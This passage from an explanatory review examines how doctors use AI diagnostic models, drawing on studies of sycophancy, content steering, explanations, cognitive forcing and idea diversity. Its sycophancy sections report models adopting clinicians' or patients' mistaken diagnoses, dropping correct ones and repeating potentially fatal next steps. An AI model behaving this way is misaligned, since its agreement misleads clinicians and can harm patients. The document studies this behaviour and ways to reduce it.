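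For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 German doctors training in general practice. Nine described using AI to check an assessment they had already formed, and one admitted that they "really just want it confirmed". The interviews don't show how often the doctors told the model what they thought.

A model's agreement with a doctor is weaker evidence if the model was given her view first. Take the earlier example in which a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly and a model 80, with independent errors. They agree on 62 patients and are right about 56 of those, so a shared diagnosis is 90% likely to be right. If the model instead repeats the doctor's diagnosis half the time and otherwise diagnoses independently, they agree on 81 patients and are right about 63, or 78%. If it always repeats her diagnosis, a shared diagnosis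 is right 70% of the time, the same as when she works alone. The doctor can't tell from the model's answer which of these cases applies.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that repetition can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose the doctor thinks gastroenteritis is 60% likely and appendicitis 40%. She names gastroenteritis, and the model replies with a finding that is twice as common in gastroenteritis as in appendicitis. If she takes this as a fair sample of the evidence, Bayes's theorem raises her estimate to 75%, and a second such finding raises it to 86%. If she had named appendicitis, the model would have picked findings that favoured appendicitis. Each user becomes surer of the idea they started with, but averaged over many users, beliefs get no closer to the truth.

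Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants told GPT-5.1 their guess and got another sequence back. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. With the chatbot's default behaviour, only 5.9% did, although participants' confidence rose. A doctor can also examine the patient, so she depends less on the model's examples than these participants did.

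### Sycophancy and content steering

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user's view whether or not the view is right. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from *content steering*, in which a model includes a clinician's diagnoses or proposed tests in what it presents as its own analysis. An item counts as steering only if the model would not have listed it without the clinician's input.

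The clinician can see sycophancy when the model replies, "You're right, this is gastroenteritis." Steering is harder to notice because gastroenteritis appears in a list that looks independent. Researchers detect steering by comparing the lists a model produces with and without the clinician's input.

The two may have the same cause. Researchers often trace sycophancy to training that rewards answers people like. But Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that four recent models adopted false claims from other sources as well as from users, and did so more often when the source was described as reliable. It made little difference whether the models were told that the user or only an independent grader would see the answer. The models seem to treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. The study tested them on multiple-choice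 questions, though, not in discussions of patients.

A doctor may therefore steer a model just by mentioning a diagnosis, even if she doesn't ask it to agree. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the two effects in tests that asked small open models short factual questions. The models often switched to an answer the user supplied, but asking again or agreeing with them almost never corrected a mistake. Saying "I think that's wrong" without offering an alternative made right answers less stable but rarely corrected wrong ones.

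Newer models still sometimes adopt a user's mistaken diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient repeated a mistaken belief over three turns without adding any medical facts. When the belief was close to the right diagnosis, nine models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did so least often, in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations.

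### GPT-4's "independent" analysis

The first evidence of content steering with practising physicians came from the trial in which GPT-4 helped both AI-first and AI-second physicians. Everett and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but they noticed signs in the transcripts that it wasn't doing so.

The researchers randomly sampled 29 encounters from each workflow and compared GPT-4's lists with the answers that AI-second physicians had written unaided. In the AI-first encounters, GPT-4 had not seen any physician's answers.

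| | GPT-4 listed all three of the physician's diagnoses | GPT-4 listed all of the physician's next steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 3% | 24% |
| AI-second | 48% | 52% |

The difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss, but the percentages are rough. Everett and colleagues planned this analysis only after the trial, and all 58 encounters came from two of the six cases. GPT-4 is also an old model. Still, the result shows why telling a model to analyse the case first may not be enough. A language model produces its answer from all the text in the conversation, which still includes the physician's answers.

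Lopez and colleagues later gave answers from the same trial to GPT-4o, a related model. In 25 sets of answers, the physician had missed the right diagnosis. Their figures imply that GPT-4o on its own listed that diagnosis in 96% of runs for these cases, but in only 61% after reading the physicians' answers. Most of the loss came from one case, in which the rate fell from 90% to 2%.

### Good and bad input in 61 hard cases

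For their main experiment, Lopez and colleagues used 61 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2024 and 2026. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, many of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration produced a list of diagnoses and next steps 20 times per case under three conditions:

- The model saw only the case.
- It also saw an expert's list, which included the right diagnosis, and sensible next steps.
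- It also saw a misleading version, without the right diagnosis and with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

The model had instructions to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. Even so, the share of runs in which it listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model's list included the right diagnosis.

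| | With expert input | With misleading input |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 configurations | +20.4 | −5.4 |
| Most affected | +44.2 (Qwen3 without reasoning) | −29.8 (GPT-4o) |
| Least affected | +9.2 (Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning) | +0.2 (Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning) |

Expert input helped all 21 configurations, while misleading input did statistically significant harm to 14. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain from expert input came from models repeating the expert's diagnoses. A model that copied the expert's whole list would have included the right diagnosis every time without reasoning.

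The 20-point gain is also in the model's list, not the doctor's. A doctor who has already listed appendicitis gains no coverage when the model repeats it, though the model may help her see that it belongs first. The misleading condition matters more for coverage because the doctor has missed the correct diagnosis. GPT-5 without reasoning listed that diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when given only the case and in 65.1% when also given the misleading input. For every 100 such patients, a doctor who showed GPT-5 her list before it answered would have about ten fewer chances to discover her mistake.

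Lopez and colleagues made the misleading lists by deleting the right diagnosis from an expert's list, so the remaining diagnoses were still sensible. A struggling doctor's list might be worse and do more harm, but it might also be less polished and influence the model less. The simulations included no doctors, so they don't show what a doctor would have done with the model's answers.

### Repeating harmful advice

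The misleading input contained 246 next steps that clinicians had judged potentially harmful, on a scale from mild harm to death. For the woman with appendicitis, one such step might be sending her home with fluids. The table shows how many of these steps the models repeated, averaged over all 21 configurations.

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
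|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Models tended to repeat the most dangerous steps less often, but GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones at least once. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%. The percentages imply only 27 potentially fatal steps, so the exact rates are uncertain.

A model can repeat a clinician's step without having been steered by the clinician. While GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps rose by 34 percentage points after it saw them, Gemini 3 Pro's rose by at most about half a point, so Gemini would probably have recommended most of the steps it repeated even if it hadn't seen them.

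### Arguing with the model

Doctors may also argue with a model after it has answered. Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose one diagnosis from its list. A simulated clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

| | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
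| Qwen3 without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

A doctor learns almost nothing when GPT-4o changes its answer to agree with her, because it does so nearly every time, whether she is right or wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning changed its answer about four times as often in response to a right argument as to a wrong one, so its agreement is better evidence that the doctor is right. But it also kept nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers when given a good argument against them, so a model that resists bad arguments can also be hard to correct.

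In 20 of the 21 configurations, models switched more often to plausible wrong diagnoses than to weak ones. Supporting reasons had less predictable effects. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 17% when the clinician just named an alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often when the clinician gave reasons (43%) than when the clinician gave none (74%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as expert judgment.

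A model can also become more compliant when a user claims to be a doctor. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) had users make false claims to challenge correct medical answers from five open models. The models gave in to 9.0% of challenges from users who claimed to be physicians and 5.1% of those from laypeople.

### Three ways to make a model less suggestible

Lopez and colleagues tested three remedies that a hospital could use without retraining a model. One was to let the model reason for longer. Misleading input lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points without reasoning, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings. Qwen3's loss fell from 11.7 to 3.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent improvement, and Gemini 3 Pro's loss was already close to zero. With longer reasoning, however, GPT-5 also accepted correct arguments much less often.

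Another remedy was to ask the models the same question 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%. When Lopez and colleagues applied the same filter to an expert's helpful steps, it kept 73.1% and removed 20.5%. The models had never repeated the remaining 6.4%.

These figures overstate the filter's benefit. A harmful step that appears in 2 of 20 runs counts fully in the 32.1%, but a doctor who asks once has only a 10% chance of seeing it. A step that appears in 12 of 20 runs passes the filter, so the doctor's chance of seeing it rises from 60% with a single run to 100%. Filtering repeated runs removes occasional mistakes, but every run includes the doctor's misleading list, which can cause the same mistake each time. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal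 steps after filtering.

The simplest remedy was to put a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's input. Lopez and colleagues tested this on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The statement restored the right diagnoses that misleading input had removed from the models' lists and kept the benefit of expert input. Claude's list included the right diagnosis in 67.3% of runs with misleading input alone, 73.0% with the statement added, and 70.5% when it saw only the case. The result fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that models give a claim less weight when its source seems less reliable.

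The statement did less to get models to rank the right diagnosis first, and only Claude clearly improved on that measure. It also didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. GPT-5 repeated 41% of the potentially fatal steps at least once when given neither the statement nor a prompt describing the user as inexperienced, and between 37% and 52% when given one or both.

A doctor who is confidently wrong is unlikely to tell the model that she is unsure. A hospital could solve this by adding that statement to every query automatically, since it did no apparent harm when the clinician's list was good. But Shapira and colleagues found that prompts that made models less likely to follow users also made them less likely to accept claims from reliable sources. Three models are too few to rule out a similar effect in medicine.

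### Two lists made separately

A more direct solution is to withhold the doctor's opinion from the model until it has answered. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that follow clinicians easily. But if the doctor reads the model's list before forming her own view, she may anchor on it.

She can avoid both problems by keeping the two assessments separate:

1. The doctor writes down her own list of possible diagnoses.
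2. She gives the model the facts of the case in a new session, without her list or any earlier discussion of the patient.
3. She compares the two lists and investigates the differences.

Either list can come first, as long as neither the doctor nor the model sees the other's before finishing. Hospital software could prepare the model's list in the background and show it only after the doctor has saved hers.

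The nephrology trial, in which GPT-5's suggestions clearly helped, kept the two assessments separate in this way. But GPT-5 never saw the doctors' answers first in any group, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the separation. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* also supports combining the two assessments. Across more than 2,000 written cases, groups that combined physicians' and models' diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models.

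The doctor's view can still reach the model through the facts she provides. Barish, Auerbach and Ranji (2026), in *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, advise hospital doctors to think first, give the model a short summary and then compare its list of diagnoses with their own. But they also advise including the features that support or contradict the working diagnosis, which could reveal that diagnosis to the model. Their sample summary describes a woman with cancer who is getting worse despite antibiotics and diuretics, which hints that her doctors suspected pneumonia and heart failure. The model still suggested a diagnosis they had missed, lung damage from her cancer drug.

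Pasting in the original notes avoids the doctor's selective summary, but notes often contain earlier diagnoses, which she would need to remove. Even then, the model has only the answers and test results that somebody thought to get. If she suspected gastroenteritis and so never pressed on the patient's abdomen, a separate session can't supply the missing finding. She can ask the model what else to examine and then go back to the patient.

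After comparing the lists, the doctor can discuss the case with the model, but she should keep the model's original list. If the model agrees with her completely, Barish and colleagues suggest asking it to argue against the leading diagnosis. This may turn up a finding she has overlooked, but if the model then changes its diagnosis, that is weak evidence that she was wrong. In Manoranjan and colleagues' simulations, models changed their leading diagnosis more often when patients expressed mild doubt without naming another disease than they did for most patients who named one.

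## Explanations, warnings and forced reflection

A doctor who keeps her own list separate from the model's still has to decide what to do when the two disagree. Designers have tried to help by pairing the model's suggestion with a warning, a confidence score, an explanation or a step that makes her think first. These additions are useful if they lead her to reject more bad suggestions without also rejecting good ones.

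### Why both kinds of advice matter

In the earlier example, an expert correctly diagnoses about nine more patients in every 100 with an AI's help. Suppose the hospital adds a general warning that AI makes mistakes, and she becomes a third less likely to accept each suggestion, right or wrong. A more selective signal might make her warier only when the AI is wrong.

| | Errors corrected per 100 patients | Right answers lost | Net gain |
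|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10.8 | 2.1 | +8.7 |
| General warning | 7.2 | 1.4 | +5.8 |
| Selective signal | 10.8 | 0.7 | +10.1 |

With the general warning, the clinician loses fewer right answers to the AI's mistakes, but she also corrects fewer of her own errors and ends up diagnosing about three fewer patients correctly. The warning would look like a success in a study that examined only the AI's mistakes.

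Overall accuracy isn't enough either, because a gain in accuracy when the AI's advice is bad can be cancelled out by an equal loss when it's good. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found that studies measured clinicians' performance with AI much more often than their agreement with it.

### Warnings and confidence scores

In a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians had advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The advice was wrong in three of them, as in the researchers' earlier trial of planted errors. One group of physicians also saw a general reminder of the model's accuracy and a confidence signal for each case.

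The reminder could make physicians warier of all advice, while the confidence signal could help them tell good advice from bad. The same group received both, so the design cannot separate their effects. Better scores on the three flawed cases would be encouraging only if physicians did just as well on the other three.

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that confidence scores may not be enough. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate. Another AI had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of its output.

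The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which this AI had low confidence. When the AI was right, workers who saw everything, including its verdict and confidence score, judged 84% correctly, compared with 71% for workers without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided workers, so they were no more accurate overall.

People evidently followed the verdict too readily despite two kinds of warning. The AI's confidence was at most 62% for these sentences, and the display labelled even 65% as low. Notes in several places also warned that the evidence and summaries could be misleading.

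### Whether explanations expose mistakes

An explanation could help a doctor judge each suggestion on its merits. If the model suggests gastroenteritis and explains why, she may notice that the explanation doesn't account for a sign of appendicitis. The University of Michigan article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a large test of this idea by Jabbour and colleagues (2023).

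The 457 participants (hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. They saw predictions from an ordinary AI in some cases and from a deliberately biased one in others. About half also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. The table shows the percentage-point change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0%.

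| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased AI by about 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect was this small even though the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This may be because a highlighted area of an X-ray shows only where the AI found something, and the clinician still has to work out what it found and whether it matters.

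Later studies have had mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. It describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, cites an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But it reports that some clinicians relied too much on AI when they found its explanations highly reassuring or were short of time.

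Explanations may affect confidence before they affect answers. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* is a study of AI that identifies genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When clinicians saw an explanation with the prediction, their confidence rose more if the prediction was right and fell more if it was wrong. This pattern is desirable, but the results were too uncertain to confirm it.

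A more attractive layout for AI explanations doesn't necessarily make experts more accurate. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 22 general practitioners explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The doctors trusted highlighted text most and took longest with flowcharts, but the layout didn't significantly affect their accuracy. They were right over 95% of the time even with the less reliable AI, so no layout could have improved their accuracy much.

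### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

A language model's explanation can be much more detailed than a highlighted image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans.

A control group had no AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as five ranked diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. In the table, following GPT-4 means giving its diagnosis, or the first one when it listed five. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

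| | Short answer | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's leading diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians spot mistakes. The comparison with the ranked list fits that conclusion, but the comparison with the short answer does not, because radiologists who read the full reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who read almost none.

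Some of the gain also came from better advice. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in one more case than with the short answer, and in three more cases than the leading diagnosis in the list. On the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 90% with the short answer, 96% with the list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning. The control group scored 78%.

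That comparison leaves out the cases in which the formats differed most. When Spitzer and colleagues kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning still did better. The format itself may help, but the study doesn't show that it makes wrong advice easier to reject than a short answer does.

The ranked list's results are more worrying for anyone who hopes that alternatives will keep a doctor's mind open. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, its second was right, but radiologists still usually gave the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete, so physicians stop considering others. The students with incomplete checklists may have made a similar mistake, since they seemed less likely to choose a diagnosis that wasn't on the sheet.

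But GPT-4's mistakes differed between formats, and those on the ranked list may have been more tempting. The ranking could also matter more than the number of diagnoses, but this study didn't test an unranked list.

### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step at the moment of decision that makes a person think instead of relying on a quick impression. Process checklists and diagnostic pauses are older examples. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice and tested three versions:

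- People used an AI-second workflow.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The 199 participants were online workers who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table covers only the first choice. Buçinca and colleagues did not report the last row, which is calculated from the first two.

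| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Implied accuracy when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of the AI's mistakes that people copied from 64% to 48%. But people did no better overall, apparently because they also rejected more good advice. They gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, these cancel out when

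**19(1 − a) = 5a**

which gives *a* = 0.79. With an AI that is right more than about four times in five, these forcing steps would make people less accurate. The exact threshold is uncertain because the 5-point loss is only an estimate, but the calculation shows why a safeguard that suits a weak model may do harm with a strong one.

Forcing people to think did not undo the AI's influence either. When the AI was wrong, participants were right only 27% of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with 49% for people who had never seen its advice. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly. Showing the AI's confidence when it was low worked no better than an explanation alone.

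Participants rated the complexity of the forcing designs at 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though chance could explain those differences. The people who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose a design by user satisfaction could easily pick a worse one.

The benefit also depended on whether participants enjoy mental effort. When participants had to name both the right ingredient and the best replacement, those who do improved from 2% to 11% on the cases the AI got wrong. The others went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

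Clinicians can dislike extra steps too. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites ophthalmologists who objected to a system that asked them to justify certain decisions. The paper's own experiment shows what can happen when advice arrives late in an emergency. Thirty-five clinicians from six American health systems watched simulated cases of injured children and decided, under time pressure, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

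In one condition, the display summarised the patient's findings as they came in and ended with a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time. With this display, clinicians had 1.8 times the odds of deciding correctly compared with no AI, and they took no longer.

Many had already answered by the time the recommendation appeared, so it worked as a check on their decision. They corrected 15 of 66 wrong answers when the recommendation was right, and gave up only 2 of 31 right answers when it was wrong. One emergency doctor said disagreement was useful even if the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think".

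But the delay also meant clinicians missed good advice. In 103 of the 306 decisions for which the AI had a correct recommendation, they moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. No group received the recommendation early, so the experiment can't show whether the delay did more good than harm.

### Asking for evidence instead of a verdict

The doctor could also ask the model for the evidence against gastroenteritis, or for questions that would help her decide, instead of asking for a diagnosis ("What does this patient have?") or a list of possibilities ("What else could it be?").

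Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises existing forms of cognitive forcing because they still explain only the machine's decision. It proposes giving people evidence for and against whichever hypothesis they are considering, without necessarily recommending one.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a finding x and a hypothesis h, it is

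**weight = log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)]**

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. In base-2 logarithms, the recent flight in the earlier invented case has a weight of +1 for a clot because it doubles the odds. The feverish child has a weight of −2 because it cuts the odds to a quarter. The weights add up to −1, or odds of 1 to 2, the same 33% as before. A doctor who sees the separate weights, rather than only a verdict, can check each one.

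In the experiment, 302 members of the public judged whether houses had low, medium or high prices. The AI's recommendation was wrong for half of the 12 houses. One group saw the recommendation and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for the hidden recommendation | Evidence on every option |
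|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing people evidence on every option was the best compromise. Compared with a recommendation, it made them 20.6 percentage points less likely to copy the AI's mistakes but 6.6 points less likely to follow its good advice, and it took no longer. Even if people had answered correctly every time they avoided a mistake, the gain and the loss would cancel out with an AI that is right 76% of the time. Evidence can also mislead people, as a recommendation can. For one house, the evidence strongly favored the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence on every option chose that price.

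In Jain and colleagues' study, people who saw only search results and selected quotations did better when the AI was right (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). No other format produced both results. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar contrast among people checking AI answers against documents. Explanations from a language model increased their reliance on the answers, while retrieved passages reduced it.

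This advantage may not last as people become more skilled. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with workers who had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the workers were now less accurate with the full output, which included a verdict and confidence score, than with no assistance. Experienced doctors might likewise need less help finding evidence.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested a related idea with experts. Clinicians who saw both a summary of the patient's findings and a recommendation did significantly better than those with no AI, but those who saw only the summary did not. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant. Still, these clinicians already knew what the findings meant, so they may have learned little from the summary, whereas a recommendation could alert them to a possible mistake.

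### Critiques and questions

Asking a model to argue against the leading diagnosis might keep clinicians from settling on it too soon. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested a similar format outside medicine, in which ChatGPT argued both for and against a claim. According to Jain and colleagues, people relied less on wrong advice but also less on right advice. In their own study, workers who saw two opposing arguments did about as well as workers without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, possibly because they ignored the arguments.

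The main trial of GPT-4 as a first or second opinion put a critique of the physician's diagnoses in the same table as GPT-4's own diagnoses, so it can't show whether the critique helped. No trial appears to have compared giving doctors only evidence against their own diagnosis with giving them an ordinary AI verdict.

Even less medical evidence supports having the AI ask questions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023), in which people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it stated them directly. No published trial seems to have compared questions with verdicts, lists and critiques among doctors using the same model on the same patients.

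Such a trial would need to let doctors gather more facts. To answer a model's question about whether the young woman's pain gets worse when she coughs, the doctor has to go back and check. A trial using written cases that already contain every finding would not measure that benefit.

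## Many experts using the same model

Even if a doctor handles a model's suggestions well, her group can lose ideas when everyone in it consults the same model. Suppose five doctors at a case conference discuss a patient who has had a fever for a month. Working alone, each lists three possible causes: tuberculosis, lymphoma and one that nobody else thought of, so together they have seven ideas. Now suppose each doctor asks the same model beforehand and gets the same five causes: tuberculosis, lymphoma, one that a single doctor had listed when working alone, and two that none of them had considered.

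| | Each doctor's list | The group's combined list |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 3 | 7 |
| The model's five causes replace the doctor's own | 5 | 5 |
| The doctor keeps her own and adds the model's | 5 or 6 | 9 |

In the second row, every doctor's list grows but the group's list shrinks, because four ideas disappear and only two new ones replace them. In the third row, the doctors' lists and the group's list all grow. The group therefore loses ideas only if the doctors drop their own or never think of them.

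Coverage can change in the same way. Suppose each doctor's own list includes the true cause 60% of the time and the model's list includes it 80% of the time. If the doctors' lists are independent, at least one of the five includes the true cause in about 99% of cases (1 − 0.4⁵). If all five adopt the model's list instead, coverage rises from 60% to 80% for each doctor but falls from 99% to 80% for the group. The group's real coverage without the model would be lower than 99% because some causes are hard for anyone to think of, like the practically invisible tumours in the example of two readers.

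A patient who sees only one doctor is better off if that doctor has the longer list. The group's list matters when somebody combines several people's ideas, as in a case conference, or when different laboratories work on the same scientific question.

### Brainstorming before AI

Taylor, Berry and Block (1958) compared groups of four with sets of four people who worked alone and then pooled their ideas. Those who worked alone produced more ideas, even after the researchers removed duplicates. This contradicted Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised group brainstorming in *Applied Imagination* (1953) and promised that people would have more ideas together than alone.

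Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, traced much of the loss to people having to take turns speaking. Those made to wait their turn had far fewer ideas, even if they couldn't hear anyone else's. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003), in *Production blocking and idea generation*, found that waiting also interrupts a person's train of thought.

Seeing other people's ideas can help or hinder people in coming up with their own. In an experiment by Nijstad and colleagues (2002), people who saw a varied set of ideas covered more topics, while those who saw a narrow set had more ideas on the same few topics. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) asked people to invent imaginary animals. Those who first saw examples with four legs, antennae and a tail tended to give their own animals the same features.

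A language model answers each person separately, so nobody has to wait. But if it gives everyone the same examples, it could narrow a group's ideas even though its members never meet.

### Better ideas that are more alike

An influential early experiment with AI was Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). Some participants could get plot ideas from a language model before writing a short story. Their stories were more creative on average than those written without help, but also more similar to one another.

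In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which each participant had submitted one idea, with or without ChatGPT's help. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes a task in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Among ChatGPT users, 94% of ideas overlapped with others, and nine people independently gave their toy the same name. According to Penn Today, every idea from people working without AI was unique.

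*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) also found that ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 were more alike than ideas from people. This was true in all five datasets, which came from four studies and included ideas for student products, environmentally friendly businesses and new uses for everyday objects. The size of the difference varied widely, and the comparisons mostly measured what models produce rather than what people do after reading it.

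GPT-4's product ideas were less varied than the students', but when potential customers rated them, GPT-4's were about seven times as likely to be in the top tenth. The student ideas that were least like any of GPT-4's tended to appeal to customers less. A company that wants one good product might therefore lose little by giving up unusual ideas, but a doctor who gives them up may miss a rare disease that the patient has.

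In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) objects that most evidence of this kind doesn't separate similar wording from similar ideas. Burtch studied contestants' code on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. As AI assistants spread, the wording of the code became more alike, but Burtch found no sign that the contestants' approaches to the problems did.

The objection doesn't explain away the product results. Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rewrite all the students' and GPT-4's ideas in a more similar style, and 80% to 90% of the gap in variety remained. The two studies' results may differ because contestants who ask for help with code have often already chosen an approach, while people who ask for a product idea have not.

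One large experiment even found that AI made people's ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) had more than 800 people suggest ideas after seeing examples from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. People who saw only human examples gradually suggested more similar ideas, because each new participant built on earlier ideas. Those who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection, although their individual ideas were no more creative.

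Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that working actively with a model may reduce variety, while merely seeing its ideas may increase it. The effect also depends on what AI use is compared with. In the toy experiment, people without AI thought separately, which already produces plenty of variety. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, they copied from one another, so a new source of ideas could easily add variety.

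The kind of help the model gives may also affect how similar people's ideas become. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became less varied when the model took the lead or made suggestions, but not in a question-based mode. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) compared giving people a list of ideas with giving them a list of strategies for having ideas. While they had the model's help, people given strategies produced more similar ideas than people who worked alone, but people given ideas did not. The study raises the possibility that people keep thinking along the same lines after they stop using the model.

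Most of these experiments used students or members of the public. Burtch's contestants were probably the closest to experts, and their approaches did not converge. Experts start with more ideas of their own, so they may be less likely to adopt the model's. The tasks also had many acceptable answers, whereas a patient usually has one correct diagnosis. If five doctors replace five different wrong diagnoses with the right one, the patient benefits even though their answers have become less varied.

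### Varied prompts and several models

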